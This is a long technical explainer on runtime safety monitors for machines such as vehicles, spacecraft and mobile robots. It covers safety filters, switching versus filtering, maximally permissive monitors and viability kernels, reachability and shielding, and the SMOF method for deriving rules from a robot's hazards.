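Suppose γ = 1 and a vehicle is four metres from the obstacle, moving at 2 m/s. Since h = 4, the limit is 4/4 − 1 = 0, so the vehicle may keep its speed or brake, but it may not accelerate. At the same speed, the limit is −0.5 (half braking) at three metres and −1 (full braking) at two metres, where h = 0. If the main controller's command is within the limit, the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter sends the limit itself, which is the closest permitted command.

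The value of γ determines how early the filter acts. At 2 m/s with γ = 1, it begins to restrict acceleration six metres from the obstacle. With γ = 4, it begins at three metres and then tightens the limit much faster.

In this example at least one command, full braking, is always permitted, because the limit never falls below −1 while h is positive or zero. Most machines have several commands, such as steering and braking, and several limits. For these, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every check to find the command closest to the main controller's command that satisfies all the limits.

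A suitable h can be hard to find. For example, a filter built only on the distance to the obstacle, −x1, would not limit the acceleration, because the distance's rate of change, −x2, does not contain the command u. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) reports that advanced filters are also hard to program by hand, so the team built a Python framework for assembling them.

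### How the designs compare

Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, tested switching and filtering on the same problem. They tested two versions of each, one using a formula for the safe set and the other using online simulation. A small spacecraft approaches another from almost 10 km away. Its speed limit falls as it gets closer, to 0.2 m/s at contact, and the main controller ignores the limit. All four designs kept the spacecraft safe.

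| Safe set | Intervention | Relative computing time | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | Switching | 1.00 | Held the spacecraft at the limit |
| Formula | Filtering | 3.25 | Slowed it before it reached the limit |
| Simulation | Switching | 11.31 | Chattered |
| Simulation | Filtering | 13.33 | Looked the same as filtering with a formula |

Simulation accounts for most of the computing time, adding about ten units, whereas filtering adds about two. The gap would be larger with a longer manoeuvre, since Dunlap and colleagues simulated only five seconds ahead. But the problem suited formulas unusually well, because the thrusters were strong enough that any spacecraft obeying the speed limits could go on obeying them. The safe set was therefore the same as the constraint set, which is rare in practice.

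The table also shows that switching does not have to cause chatter. The version with a formula avoided it because its backup command held the spacecraft at the speed limit instead of steering it somewhere else.

Hobbs and colleagues write that filtering eliminates chatter, but Jäger and colleagues point out that near the edge of the safe set, small fluctuations can turn a limit on and off repeatedly. Jäger and colleagues were arguing for their own switching design, however, and the monitor that chattered in the docking simulation was a switching one. They also warn that a filter's limits can contradict each other. If a truck is following closely, for example, one rule may require braking while another forbids it, and then no command satisfies both. This point is harder to dismiss, and Hobbs and colleagues themselves recommend keeping a backup controller for when the filter finds no solution.

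Another way to avoid abrupt changes is to blend the two controllers, giving the backup controller more weight as the system nears danger. But a mixture of two safe commands can be unsafe. If the main controller steers left around a pillar and the backup controller steers right, the average of their commands steers straight into it. Jäger and colleagues consider blending hard to prove safe for this sort of reason.

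Simulation is easier to adapt than a stored safe set when conditions change. If a new obstacle appears or the machine picks up a heavy load, the monitor only has to update its map or model before the next simulation, whereas engineers may have to recalculate a stored safe set from scratch. Safe sets defined by simple formulas are also easy to update. The delivery robot's monitor can account for a wet floor by using a lower braking rate in the same equation, provided it receives a signal that the floor is wet.

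Switching with a formula is the obvious choice for a machine with a simple safe set and a slow computer. Filtering is worth the extra computing when the machine carries passengers or delicate equipment. Simulation suits machines whose safe set nobody can write down, as long as the computer can reliably finish the simulation in time.

### Machines that cannot simply stop

For a floor robot, the obvious safe final state is standing still. Where a vehicle stops also matters, since a car stopped on a railway crossing is not safe. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its equivalent is a loiter circle, a loop through clear air that it can repeat until its fuel runs out. In one of their spacecraft examples, Hobbs and colleagues handle limited fuel by treating the remaining fuel as part of the state and an empty tank as a violation.

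A spacecraft can wait near a target spacecraft without using fuel. Dunlap and colleagues use "parking orbits", closed loops around the target that gravity alone maintains. To enter one from 500 m directly above the target, the spacecraft must be drifting backwards at about 1 m/s relative to it. It then circles the target once every 102 minutes.

Such an orbit requires exactly the right speed at each point, and the slightest disturbance pushes the spacecraft off it. The backup controller therefore has to keep steering the spacecraft back, and cannot switch off the engines once the spacecraft reaches the orbit.

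Dunlap and colleagues place these orbits within a series of four plans. Plan A is the main controller. Plan B is a monitor that corrects individual commands and hands control straight back. In Plan C, the spacecraft goes to a parking orbit and waits there, for instance while people investigate a fault. Plan D is a last resort to avoid losing the spacecraft, such as pointing its solar panels at the Sun and its antenna at the Earth.

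### What a monitor can enforce

Monitors can enforce only certain kinds of requirement. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies which ones for monitors that watch a program and halt it before it takes a forbidden step. The paper formalizes Rushby's informal argument that a kernel can prevent only faults of commission, and extends it to monitors outside a kernel.

His argument starts from the fact that a monitor can act only on what the program has done so far. It can therefore enforce a requirement only if every violation occurs at a definite moment and nothing that happens later can undo it. Computer scientists call such requirements safety properties, even when violating them could not hurt anyone. "The robot never exceeds 3 m/s" is a safety property.

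A monitor cannot enforce the requirement "the robot eventually delivers the box" by halting the robot. However long the robot has taken, it might still deliver the box, so the requirement has never definitely failed. Halting the robot would only ensure that it fails. Requirements that something good eventually happens are called liveness properties.

In Schneider's example from online shopping, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything else before providing the service. But it cannot make the seller provide it, because the seller can simply do nothing. Similarly, a monitor could stop a robot from picking up a second box before it has delivered the first, but the robot could still stand in the corridor and never deliver it.

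A monitor cannot enforce every safety property, however. "The robot delivers the box within ten minutes" is a safety property because a violation is definite once ten minutes have passed. Schneider points out that a monitor cannot enforce such a deadline by halting the program, because time keeps passing. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, made this precise by distinguishing actions that a monitor can prevent from events that it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A requirement is enforceable only if every violation comes from an action that the monitor can prevent. A ban on logging in for three minutes after a failure meets this condition, but a rule that every request must receive an answer within three minutes does not.

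A monitor cannot stop a moving car two feet from a wall by halting its software, because momentum keeps the car moving. The monitor can only observe that momentum, just as it can only observe the clock when a program is about to miss its deadline. Engineers make "never hit the wall" enforceable by replacing it with "never leave the safe set", because the machine can leave the safe set only through a command that the monitor can block.

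Monitors that can do more than halt a system can enforce more rules. Basin and colleagues mention later work on monitors that insert actions of their own. Rushby's proposed rule for the Airbus A340, that the fuel pumps must run at least once an hour, sets a deadline. A monitor can enforce it by switching on the pumps, but not by shutting systems down.

By the same logic, a monitor that could drive to the right shelf and put down the box could enforce the delivery. Abate and colleagues explain that this defeats the purpose, because guaranteeing that a machine reaches its goal essentially requires designing a controller that gets it there. Engineers added the monitor because they could not verify such a controller. A monitor can still enforce the order of tasks. For example, it can keep a cleaning robot out of an operating theatre until the robot has been disinfected, and it only has to store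 whether that has happened.

Some engineers also try to keep the mission achievable. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes checking high-level driving commands to see whether the vehicle could still reach its remaining checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its budget. For an electric van, this could mean always keeping enough charge to reach the remaining stops and return. Keeping the mission possible is a safety property because any violation happens at a definite moment. But a van can satisfy it by staying parked with a full battery. If the budget includes time, waiting will eventually make the mission impossible, and the monitor could prevent that only by driving the van itself.

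## What makes a monitor maximally permissive?

A monitor is maximally permissive if it passes every command that leaves some way to keep the machine safe afterwards and blocks all others. It needs the largest possible safe set and a rule that allows every command that keeps the machine inside that set.

Any safe set prevents accidents, but a small one can make the machine useless. A delivery robot that never leaves its charging point stays in a safe set with a single state. The largest safe set is the viability kernel, which *Safe Value Functions* (2021) defines as all the states from which the machine can avoid failure forever. For the vehicle approaching an obstacle, the kernel is the set where h ≥ 0.

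A monitor can use the whole kernel and still be too strict. The filter with γ = 1 prevents the vehicle from accelerating when it is 4 m from the obstacle and moving at 2 m/s. But full acceleration for a tenth of a second would be safe, because the vehicle would still be 3.8 m away and would need only 2.2 m to stop.

### Why there is only one largest set

It is not obvious that a largest safe set exists. There could be two different safe sets, neither of which could be enlarged without becoming unsafe, and engineers would then have to choose between them.

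There is exactly one largest safe set, because the union of safe sets is also safe. Suppose A and B are safe sets. From every state in A, some command keeps the machine in A, and the same is true of B. A machine in the union of A and B is in at least one of them, so some command keeps it in that set and therefore in the union. The same argument applies to the union of all safe sets, which contains every other safe set and is therefore the largest.

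In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) describe the most permissive shield as the union of all shields, which allows an action if at least one safe shield allows it.

The overlap of two safe sets is not always safe. Two monitors can each be maximally permissive for their own hazard but together permit no command. For example, one may require braking while the other forbids it because a truck is close behind.

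### Deleting states with no way out

If the machine has a limited number of states, a computer can find the kernel by elimination. Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz, in *Permissive strategies* (2002), give the procedure:

1. Start with every state that does not itself violate the safety invariant.
2. Delete any state from which every command leads to a violation or to a deleted state.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to delete.

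Every remaining state has a command that leads to another remaining state, so the remaining states form a safe set. It is also the largest safe set, because the procedure deletes only states from which the machine cannot stay safe.

Other things may move too, such as a person who steps into the robot's path, so Bernet and colleagues treat the problem as a game between the controller and its surroundings. A command counts as a way out only if the machine stays in the set whatever the surroundings do next.

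For example, the procedure can be applied to a robot that is between 0 and 4 cells from a wall and has a speed of 0, 1 or 2. At each step the robot can change its speed by at most 1, and it then moves towards the wall by a number of cells equal to its new speed. It crashes if its new speed is greater than the number of cells between it and the wall.

The procedure deletes only one of the 15 states. At 0 cells from the wall and speed 2, the robot can slow only to speed 1, so it has to move at least one cell and hits the wall. From every other state, the robot can avoid a collision. For example, at one cell and speed 2, it can slow to speed 1, move to the wall and stop there.

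The maximally permissive monitor allows these new speeds:

| Current speed | 0 cells left | 1 cell | 2 cells | 3 cells | 4 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 2 | deleted | 1 | 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |

Most of the forbidden commands would cause an immediate crash, but two would not. When the robot is two cells from the wall at speed 1, accelerating to speed 2 takes it exactly to the wall without hitting it. The robot is then in the deleted state and will crash at the next step, so the monitor must forbid the acceleration. For the same reason, the monitor must forbid the robot to hold speed 2 when it is two cells away.

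With a top speed of 3, one round of deletion is no longer enough. The first round deletes speed 2 at the wall, and speed 3 at the wall or one cell from it. The second round deletes speed 3 at two cells, because even if the robot slows to speed 2, it reaches the wall in a state that the first round deleted. In general, a robot at speed v needs v(v − 1)/2 cells to stop, which is its braking distance on this grid.

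### Supervisors, reachability and shields

Several fields use this construction under different names. In the 1980s, Ramadge and Wonham developed supervisory control, a theory for systems whose state changes through discrete events, such as factories and computer networks. A supervisor can disable some events, such as a machine starting a job, but not others, such as the machine breaking down.

Ramadge and Wonham's *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* reduced the search for a supervisor to finding the largest "controllable" part of the legal behaviour. A part is controllable if uncontrollable events cannot push the system out of it. Wonham and Ramadge's *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language* shows how to calculate the largest such part much as in the grid example, by starting with everything legal and applying the same operation until nothing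 changes.

Machines that move smoothly have infinitely many states, so a computer cannot check them one by one. Engineers can instead use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which calculates how close the machine would come to failure if it took the best evasive action while disturbances such as wind were as bad as possible. The result is a single number for each state, positive inside the kernel and zero at its edge. For the vehicle approaching an obstacle, the best evasive action is full braking, so the number is the distance left once the vehicle has stopped:

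−x1 − x2²/2.

This is half of h. At four metres and 2 m/s, it is 2 m.

Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, use this number to describe every safe command. While the number is positive, any command is safe for the moment. When it reaches zero, only commands that keep it from falling are safe. The usual design, called least restrictive control, intervenes only when the number reaches zero, and then applies the strongest evasive command. Despite the name, this can be stricter than necessary, because several commands may be safe at zero. Borquez and colleagues' smoother version chooses the safe command closest to the main controller's command.

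Shields for software that learns by trial and error also rely on the kernel. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) models the learning software and its surroundings as players in a game, and computes the states from which the software can always avoid failure. The shield blocks only the actions that leave those states. Permissiveness is especially valuable here because the software cannot learn that an action is good if the shield always blocks it.

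### The cost of finding the kernel

The deletion procedure requires little computation per state, but the large number of states is a problem. According to *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023), the computation needed to build and solve the game grows in proportion to the number of states.

*The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, a 1989 survey by Ramadge and Wonham, gives the example of two users who share one resource. Each user is idle, requesting the resource or using it, so together they have 3 × 3 = 9 states. Ten such users have 59,049 states, and twenty have about 3.5 billion. The number of states also grows quickly for continuous machines. If a computer divides each variable into 100 steps, a vehicle with one position and one speed has 10,000 grid points, and a machine with six variables has a trillion.

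Borquez and colleagues simulated a rocket with six variables: two for its position, one for its angle, and three for the rates at which these change. They considered a grid unsuitable, so they trained a neural network to estimate the reachability number instead. Training took about two hours on one graphics card. They then tested the network to bound its error. The bound holds with high confidence, which is a weaker guarantee than a proof that covers every state.

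Learning the monitor's rule directly does not avoid this problem. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a learned filter may not keep the machine where it can still avoid failure. That depends on how carefully the researchers design the training.

Another way to reduce the computing time is to split the system up. Brorholt and colleagues did this for a line of ten cars, in which each car must keep a gap of 0 to 200 metres from the car in front. Each car has its own shield, which uses only the car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. At first this failed because no car can prevent the one behind from hitting it. They solved the problem by designing each shield on the assumption that the car behind also has a working shield. In their two case studies, splitting the problem up cut the computing time from hours to seconds.

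Giving each car its own shield is less permissive than using one shield for the whole line. A single shield could let two cars drive very close together, as long as it made them brake at the same moment. Separate shields cannot coordinate braking, so each car needs a gap large enough for anything the car ahead might do.

### Simpler sets lose good states

Engineers often use a simpler safe set instead of the kernel. *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics* (2025), which is about controlling a body's orientation, uses ellipsoids. Any such set lies inside the kernel, so the monitor is still safe, but it forbids some states that the machine could have used safely.

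Hobbs and colleagues provide an example in which one can calculate the loss. A vehicle must stay within 1 m of a central point and keep its speed at or below 1 m/s in either direction. Its acceleration can be at most 1 m/s² either way. They choose a backup controller that steers the vehicle towards the centre, and use the ellipse

1.2·x1² + 0.2·x1·x2 + 1.1·x2² ≤ 1

as the safe set, where x1 is the position and x2 the speed.

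The constraint set is a square with an area of 4. In two corners of the square, the vehicle is moving quickly towards a nearby limit and cannot stop in time. These corners have a combined area of 1/3, so the kernel's area is about 3.67. The ellipse has an area of π/√1.31, or about 2.74, which is 75% of the kernel's area. It excludes some harmless states, such as a vehicle at rest 0.95 m from the centre, which could stay there forever.

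The loss can be much greater when there are more variables. A circle that just fits inside a square fills 79% of it, but a six-dimensional ball fills only about 8% of its box. This comparison shows how much a simple shape can leave out, but it doesn't estimate the loss for any particular machine, because real kernels are not boxes and engineers can stretch an ellipsoid to fit.

Monitors that search for an escape route at every step do not need to store a large set of safe states. The predictive safety filters described in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) can permit states that no simple formula would include, but only if they find an escape route within the time they look ahead.

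### When the machine must also finish its task

A single most permissive monitor always exists if the only requirement is to avoid certain states, but one may not exist if the monitor also has to ensure that the machine eventually completes a task.

Suppose a robot with a box is standing outside the right room. At each step it can wait or deliver the box, and the monitor can force a delivery by forbidding it to wait any longer. A monitor that allows six waits is more permissive than one that allows five, and both guarantee a delivery. No monitor that guarantees a delivery is maximally permissive, because another could always allow one more wait. A monitor that allowed everything these monitors allow would let the robot wait forever, and the box might never arrive.

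The earlier argument about combining sets therefore fails, because each additional wait is allowed by some monitor in the series, but none of them allows waiting for ever. Bernet and colleagues proved more generally that if a problem has a single most permissive solution, that solution simply keeps the system within a set of states, as in a pure safety problem.

Engineers can get a best monitor back by setting a limit, such as ten waits. The count then becomes part of the state, and exceeding the limit is a violation. Bernet and colleagues use counters in a similar way to turn harder problems into safety problems. The mathematics does not determine whether ten waits are better than twenty, so someone has to choose the limit.

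Requiring only that the task remains possible also helps. Majumdar and Schmuck (2020), in *Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game*, note that a unique maximal supervisor exists for processes that end, even if the supervisor must always leave a way to finish. In general, none exists for processes that run forever and must keep achieving something.

A monitor can leave the machine a way to finish its task, but the machine may not take it, just as a van with a full battery may stay parked. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) shows that software behind a shield is certain to reach its goal if it is "fair", which roughly means it does not ignore any permitted action forever.

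### Maximal for which machine?

A monitor is maximally permissive only relative to the interventions available to it. The F-16's collision avoidance system has only one manoeuvre, the roll and pull-up. If a pilot is flying towards a mountainside, a turn might still work after it is too late to climb over the top. Even if the system makes the best possible use of its one manoeuvre, it has to act before it is too late to climb.

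Hobbs and colleagues report that a related system for avoiding other aircraft considers nine manoeuvres. With several to choose from, a monitor can wait until only one would still work and then start it. But engineers must verify each additional manoeuvre. They can check a small fixed set in advance, and pilots find a familiar manoeuvre easier to trust. The F-16's designers therefore had good reasons to accept a smaller safe set.

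The result also depends on the model. Machin and colleagues warn that if engineers leave out a connection between two variables, the model will contain movements that the real machine cannot make. For example, a robot may be unable to accelerate quickly with its arm extended. If the model omits this limit, the monitor will guard against a sudden acceleration that can never happen. The monitor will still be safe, but it may be stricter than necessary, and the analysis will not reveal the excess strictness.

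The opposite mistake, such as leaving out a wet floor, is dangerous because it makes the calculated kernel too large.

### Waiting until the last moment

A maximally permissive monitor intervenes only at the last moment when it can still prevent an accident, so even a small error in its model can lead to one. Consider a car travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary truck. If its brakes can slow it at 8 m/s², it needs 25 metres to stop, so the monitor starts braking exactly 25 metres from the truck. If the brakes are 5% weaker than the model predicts, the car hits the truck at about 4.5 m/s. If the brakes have their full strength but start a tenth of a second late, it hits the truck at about 5.7 m/s.

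The impact is surprisingly hard because a braking car loses most of its speed near the end. It slows from 5.7 m/s to a standstill over the last two metres, which take about 0.7 seconds.

Borquez and colleagues encountered a mild version of this problem in their rocket simulation. The rocket had to reach a landing pad within one second, and the monitor had to keep it within the states from which it could do so. With the least restrictive filter, the rocket narrowly missed the pad. The researchers attribute the miss to a slight delay in switching caused by the simulation's half-millisecond time steps.

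Late interventions also tend to be harsh, since only the strongest command may still work, and this can hurt the machine's performance and its passengers' comfort. Borquez and colleagues tried filters with different values of γ on the rocket, where a higher value lets the main controller get closer to the edge before the filter acts. They measured a cost that combined the thrust used with the distance from the pad. Raising γ to about 1 reduced the cost, but raising it further increased the cost slightly. With more freedom, the main controller steered the rocket close to the edge, and the corrections the filter then made to keep it from crossing added to the cost.

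### Building the error into the model

Supporters of the ideal can answer that the car's monitor was using the wrong model. If the brakes may be 5% weaker than expected, the model should include this, and the kernel should contain only states from which the car can stop with the weaker brakes. Allowing for an error this small makes the monitor start braking only 1.3 metres earlier, at 26.3 metres instead of 25.

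The same approach works for other errors. Engineers specify a range of disturbances, such as gusts, slippery floors and late measurements, and keep only the states from which the machine can stay safe whatever happens within that range. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability usually defines the safe set this way, and the game between controller and surroundings can also include these disturbances. The largest such set is still unique, but it is smaller than it would be without them.

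Sometimes it is much smaller. Suppose the floor in the grid example is slippery, so that the robot may slide one extra cell whenever it moves. The procedure now also deletes the state with speed 2 one cell from the wall, because slowing to speed 1 could still take the robot two cells forward. That leaves 13 of the 15 states, but the robot can no longer accelerate to speed 2 anywhere in the grid, which halves its top speed. Even from four cells away, it could slide to within one cell of the wall while moving at speed 2.

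A more pessimistic model can keep the robot from moving at all. If the brakes might fail at every step, a moving robot could keep going until it hit the wall, so the only safe states are those in which it stands still, and the only permitted command is to stay still. Other systems may have no safe states. *Reducing Conservatism in Model-Invariant Safety-Preserving Control of Propofol Anesthesia Using Falsification* (2018), on the automatic control of an anaesthetic, notes that if the kernel is empty, no allowed input can meet the safety requirement.

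A monitor can be more permissive if it accepts a small risk of failure. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* requires only that the machine avoid failure with high probability over a limited time. However, the risk accumulates over repeated trips. If each trip has a 0.1% chance of failure and the trips are independent, the chance of at least one failure in a thousand trips is 63%.

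Someone therefore has to decide which errors the monitor should account for. Maximal permissiveness only means that the monitor is no stricter than the chosen assumptions require, so it does not help with that decision.

The F-16's designers measured how much margin they could add before it bothered pilots. In a 1995 study that Hobbs and colleagues describe, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. They then rated the timing of each recovery and their own anxiety. Based on the results, the designers do not count a takeover as a nuisance if it happens less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. A system that acts one second early is not maximally permissive in the mathematical sense, but an alert pilot would not have used that second.

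## How are a monitor's rules derived from the hazards of a particular robot?

The deletion procedure starts from a list of forbidden states and assumes that the monitor can block any single command. For a real robot, somebody has to draw up the list, and the monitor may have only a brake and a lock. The Toulouse group's method, SMOF (Safety Monitoring Framework), is designed for this situation. Engineers identify the hazards and turn each one into a safety invariant. They then describe the robot by a small number of states, and a program searches for rules that keep it out of the catastrophic states without making it useless. Finally, the engineers check that the rules for different hazards do not conflict.

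*Elicitation of Executable Safety Rules for Critical Autonomous Systems* (Mekki-Mokhtar, Blanquart and colleagues, 2012) uses an early version of the method to derive rules for a robot that helps people walk. The group later applied SMOF to the SAPHARI robot, made by KUKA, and to a robot that inspects runway lights.

### From diagrams to invariants

SMOF begins with HAZOP-UML, a systematic search for possible accidents. Engineers draw diagrams of every interaction between the robot and its operator during a job. They then combine each item in the diagrams with guide words such as "no" and "other than", and ask what each combination would mean in practice.

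Masson did this for the runway robot, a prototype from the French company Sterela. It works at night and holds a light sensor out to one side, 15 to 20 cm above the lamps. The operator stands at the end of the runway with a tablet and cannot see the robot. The diagrams include the item "the operator loads the map". Combined with "other than", it becomes "the operator loads the wrong map", and the robot might then plan a route through a forbidden part of the airfield.

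The diagrams gave 1,623 combinations. Of these, 226 had a concrete interpretation and 97 could do some harm. The harmful ones were grouped into ten hazards, and a monitor could deal with four: driving too fast, blocking the runway during an emergency landing, entering a forbidden zone and hitting an obstacle. Operating rules covered five others. One such rule requires the control tower to confirm which runway the robot will inspect. The remaining hazard, debris left on the runway, was left to the mechanical design.

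Engineers have to turn hazards into invariants by hand, and Masson notes that no method exists for this step. "Never enter a forbidden zone" is easy to express as an invariant, because the monitor can calculate the distance to the zone. The hazard of the robot blocking the runway was harder. The original plan was for the robot to drive itself off in an emergency, but then its navigation, battery and motors would all have needed certification. Masson proposed that the operator fetch the robot instead, which is possible only if the operator knows where it is. The invariant therefore became "the robot must not move while communication is down", and the rule was to stop the robot as soon as the link fails.

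LAAS-CNRS's project page *Case studies* gives a looser version for the same robot, which only forbids travelling a long distance without communication. This version would let the robot keep working through a short interruption, but the operator might have to search a longer stretch of dark runway, since the robot covers 42 m in half a minute at its top speed of 1.4 m/s. The hazard analysis does not show which version is better.

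### Six states for one arm

Machin and colleagues explain the rest of the method with the SAPHARI robot's arm, which must not extend beyond the base when the base is moving at speed V0 or more. Engineers choose a margin m below V0 that gives the brakes time to work. This divides the speed into three bands. The arm has two positions, so there are six states:

| | Slow (below V0 − m) | Near the limit (V0 − m to V0) | Fast (V0 or more) |
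|---|---|---|---|
| Arm folded | Safe | Warning | Warning |
| Arm extended | Safe | Warning | Catastrophic |

The engineers enter these states into a model checker, NuSMV, which examines every sequence of states a model allows. They also enter the physical limits on how the states can change. For example, the speed can move only to a neighbouring band, so the robot cannot jump from slow to fast. The engineers assume nothing about the main controller, so the model includes everything the robot could physically do.

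A warning state is one from which the robot can reach the catastrophic state in a single step. The robot only has to accelerate if its arm is extended and its speed is near the limit, or extend its arm if the arm is folded and its speed is high. If the arm is folded and the speed is near the limit, the robot would have to do both in the same step, which is unlikely but possible.

### Safety, validity and permissiveness

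The rules must meet three requirements, which SMOF expresses in computation tree logic, a notation for statements about possible futures. In this notation, A means "in every future", E means "in at least one future", G means "at all times" and F means "at some time".

Safety is AG ¬cata: in every future, at all times, the robot is not in a catastrophic state.

Validity means that the monitor applies an intervention i only when its precondition p is true, written AG (i → p). For example, a rule that locked the arm in its folded position when the arm was already extended would be invalid.

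Permissiveness means that the robot can still do its tasks. SMOF measures this by whether the robot can still reach each state s that is not catastrophic, and distinguishes three grades:

| Grade | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reachability | EF s | The robot can get to s from its starting state. |
| Universal reachability | AG EF s | The robot can still get to s, whatever it has done so far. |
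| Continuous reachability | AG EF (s ∧ EG s) | The robot can always get to s and can then stay there indefinitely. |

Suppose the monitor makes an emergency stop that only a technician can release. Driving is simply reachable, because the robot could have driven anywhere before the stop, but it is not universally reachable, because the stopped robot cannot start again. If the monitor instead brakes only briefly, the robot can return to the state in which it braked but cannot stay there, so that state is universally but not continuously reachable.

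When SMOF checks permissiveness, it ignores routes that require two independent variables to change at the same moment, because a robot should not count as able to do something if it can do it only through such a coincidence.

This standard differs from the maximal permissiveness of supervisory control, which preserves as much safe behaviour as possible. Machin and colleagues object that supervisory control does not let engineers prefer one state to another. But reachability does not measure how long a task takes, because a step in the model has no fixed length. A one-second detour and a ten-minute detour count the same.

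### Finding the rules for the arm

The monitor can brake the base or lock the arm in its folded position. Engineers can build the rules one at a time, with NuSMV displaying a route to the catastrophic state at each round:

1. The arm is extended near the limit and the robot accelerates. It is too late to lock the arm, so the monitor must brake.
2. The arm is folded near the limit, and the robot accelerates and extends the arm in the same step. Either intervention would work. The engineers choose the lock because it leaves the robot free to go faster.
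3. The arm is folded at high speed and then extends. Either intervention would work again, and the engineers again choose the lock.

With these three rules in place, NuSMV finds no route to the catastrophic state. The robot can always reach the other five states, and it can stay in any of them except the one where the monitor brakes. It must slow down before extending the arm.

SMOF can also search for rules automatically. In each of the three warning states, the monitor could brake, lock the arm, do both or do neither, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. Only three are safe, valid and universally permissive. They differ in whether the monitor locks the arm, brakes or does both at high speed with the arm folded. Locking the arm without braking is best because the robot can then stay at high speed.

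According to LAAS-CNRS, the group also tried treating the search as a game between the monitor and an adversary, but abandoned this version because of its performance.

### Boxes that slide off the base

Boxes on the SAPHARI robot's base can slide off if the robot drives faster than a limit V1. The model again has six states, which combine three speed bands with whether a sensor detects a box on the base. The search found no acceptable rule set with braking as the only intervention. A box could appear without warning, so the robot had to stay slow even when empty.

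Machin and colleagues then added the gripper to the model. The gripper can be closed and empty, open, or closed around a box, and the monitor can prevent it from opening or closing. They also assumed that only the robot puts boxes on its base, so a box can get there only from the gripper. A box in the gripper is therefore the missing warning. The robot can drive fast when there is nothing in the gripper or on the base.

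The search now found 32 acceptable rule sets. All of them apply the brake in each of the five warning states. In each of these states the monitor can also lock the gripper or leave it alone, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possibilities. One of the 32 uses only the brake, so the gripper sensor and the assumption about who loads the boxes were enough without the extra interventions.

If this assumption is wrong and a worker puts a box on the base while the robot is moving fast, the monitor cannot prevent it and will react too late. That risk may be acceptable for a box of parts, since the alternative is a robot that always drives slowly. The assumption would be harder to justify if breaking the workplace rule could kill someone.

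### Rules that conflict

Because SMOF handles each invariant separately, two rule sets can require incompatible interventions at the same moment. Engineers check for this by merging the models. The arm and box models both use the robot's speed but divide it at different points. Together, their four thresholds (V0 − m, V0, V1 − m and V1) divide speed into five bands.

When Machin and colleagues merged the two models, any pair of interventions could occur together. They then specified that V0 is lower than V1 − m, so the arm rules brake only at speeds where the box rules do nothing. The arm lock can still coincide with braking or with a gripper lock, but these interventions are compatible.

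NuSMV detects direct contradictions by itself. If one rule requires the robot to slow down and another requires it to speed up, the model has no possible next state. The model is too coarse to show other conflicts, so in Masson's version, engineers list the pairs of interventions that must never coincide, and NuSMV checks AG ¬(i ∧ j) for each pair. The check can miss a conflict that is not in the model and that nobody thought to list.

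The merged model also needs a new permissiveness check, because an intervention against one hazard can block a state the robot needs for something else. The runway robot's four rule sets passed both checks.

### Where the search failed

The hazard analysis of the SAPHARI robot produced 13 invariants, and the monitor could handle seven. Masson re-examined two of these along with the four from the runway robot:

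| Robot | What must not happen | First result | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway | Driving too fast | Brake near the limit | None needed |
| Runway | Moving without communication | Stop when the link fails | None needed |
| Runway | Entering a forbidden zone | Safe, but the robot stays stopped | Let a person move it |
| Runway | Hitting an obstacle | Safe, but the robot cannot measure lamps | Add a sensor and a steering limit |
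| SAPHARI | Driving fast with the arm extended | Safe with braking, but the robot can never drive fast | Add an arm lock |
| SAPHARI | Tilting a box in the gripper | No safe rules | Add a gripper lock |

The first attempt failed for four of the six invariants. Masson chose the two SAPHARI cases for what they showed about the method's problems, so this failure rate is not typical. But the first attempt also failed for two of the runway robot's four invariants, and those four were the complete set.

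The tilted box was the only case with no safe rules. The monitor could stop the arm from rotating, but it could not stop the gripper from picking up an already tilted box. The engineers considered allowing tilted boxes inside the storage area, where parts would fall only a short distance, but a gripper lock made this exception unnecessary.

Avoiding obstacles was the hardest problem. The runway robot has to pass its sensor directly over the lamps, so its normal work takes place in a warning state. Its two laser scanners could not distinguish a lamp from a person, so the engineers added a third scanner above lamp height. The robot would still have halted at the first lamp and stayed there if the monitor's only intervention were a full stop, so they added one that prevents it from steering any closer to the lamps. The monitor applies this limit the whole time the robot is measuring.

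A simple model with one point-sized obstacle had 16 warning states, and the search found a suitable rule set. The rules stop the robot for tall obstacles and limit its steering for low ones. A more realistic model, with several obstacles of different sizes, had 94 warning states. With two interventions, that allows 4⁹⁴ combinations, or about 4 × 10⁵⁶. SMOF discards most of them without checking each one, but the thorough search still could not finish in a reasonable time. A faster search that can miss solutions took four minutes and found none.

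Masson then used the solution to the simple model to write the rules for the larger one by hand. NuSMV confirmed that these rules were safe and universally permissive. Checking the rules was much easier than finding them, as in Sha's sorting example.

### Three ways to repair a failed search

When a search failed, SMOF originally reported only that it had found no solution. Masson developed three remedies. The first is a diagnostic tool that takes a safe but overly strict rule set, lists the states the robot can no longer reach, and identifies the interventions responsible. For the runway robot whose only intervention was a full stop, the tool found that the robot could never move with a lamp under its sensor, which immediately showed that the rules were useless for the job. Engineers still have to choose which failed rule set to examine, and there may be many.

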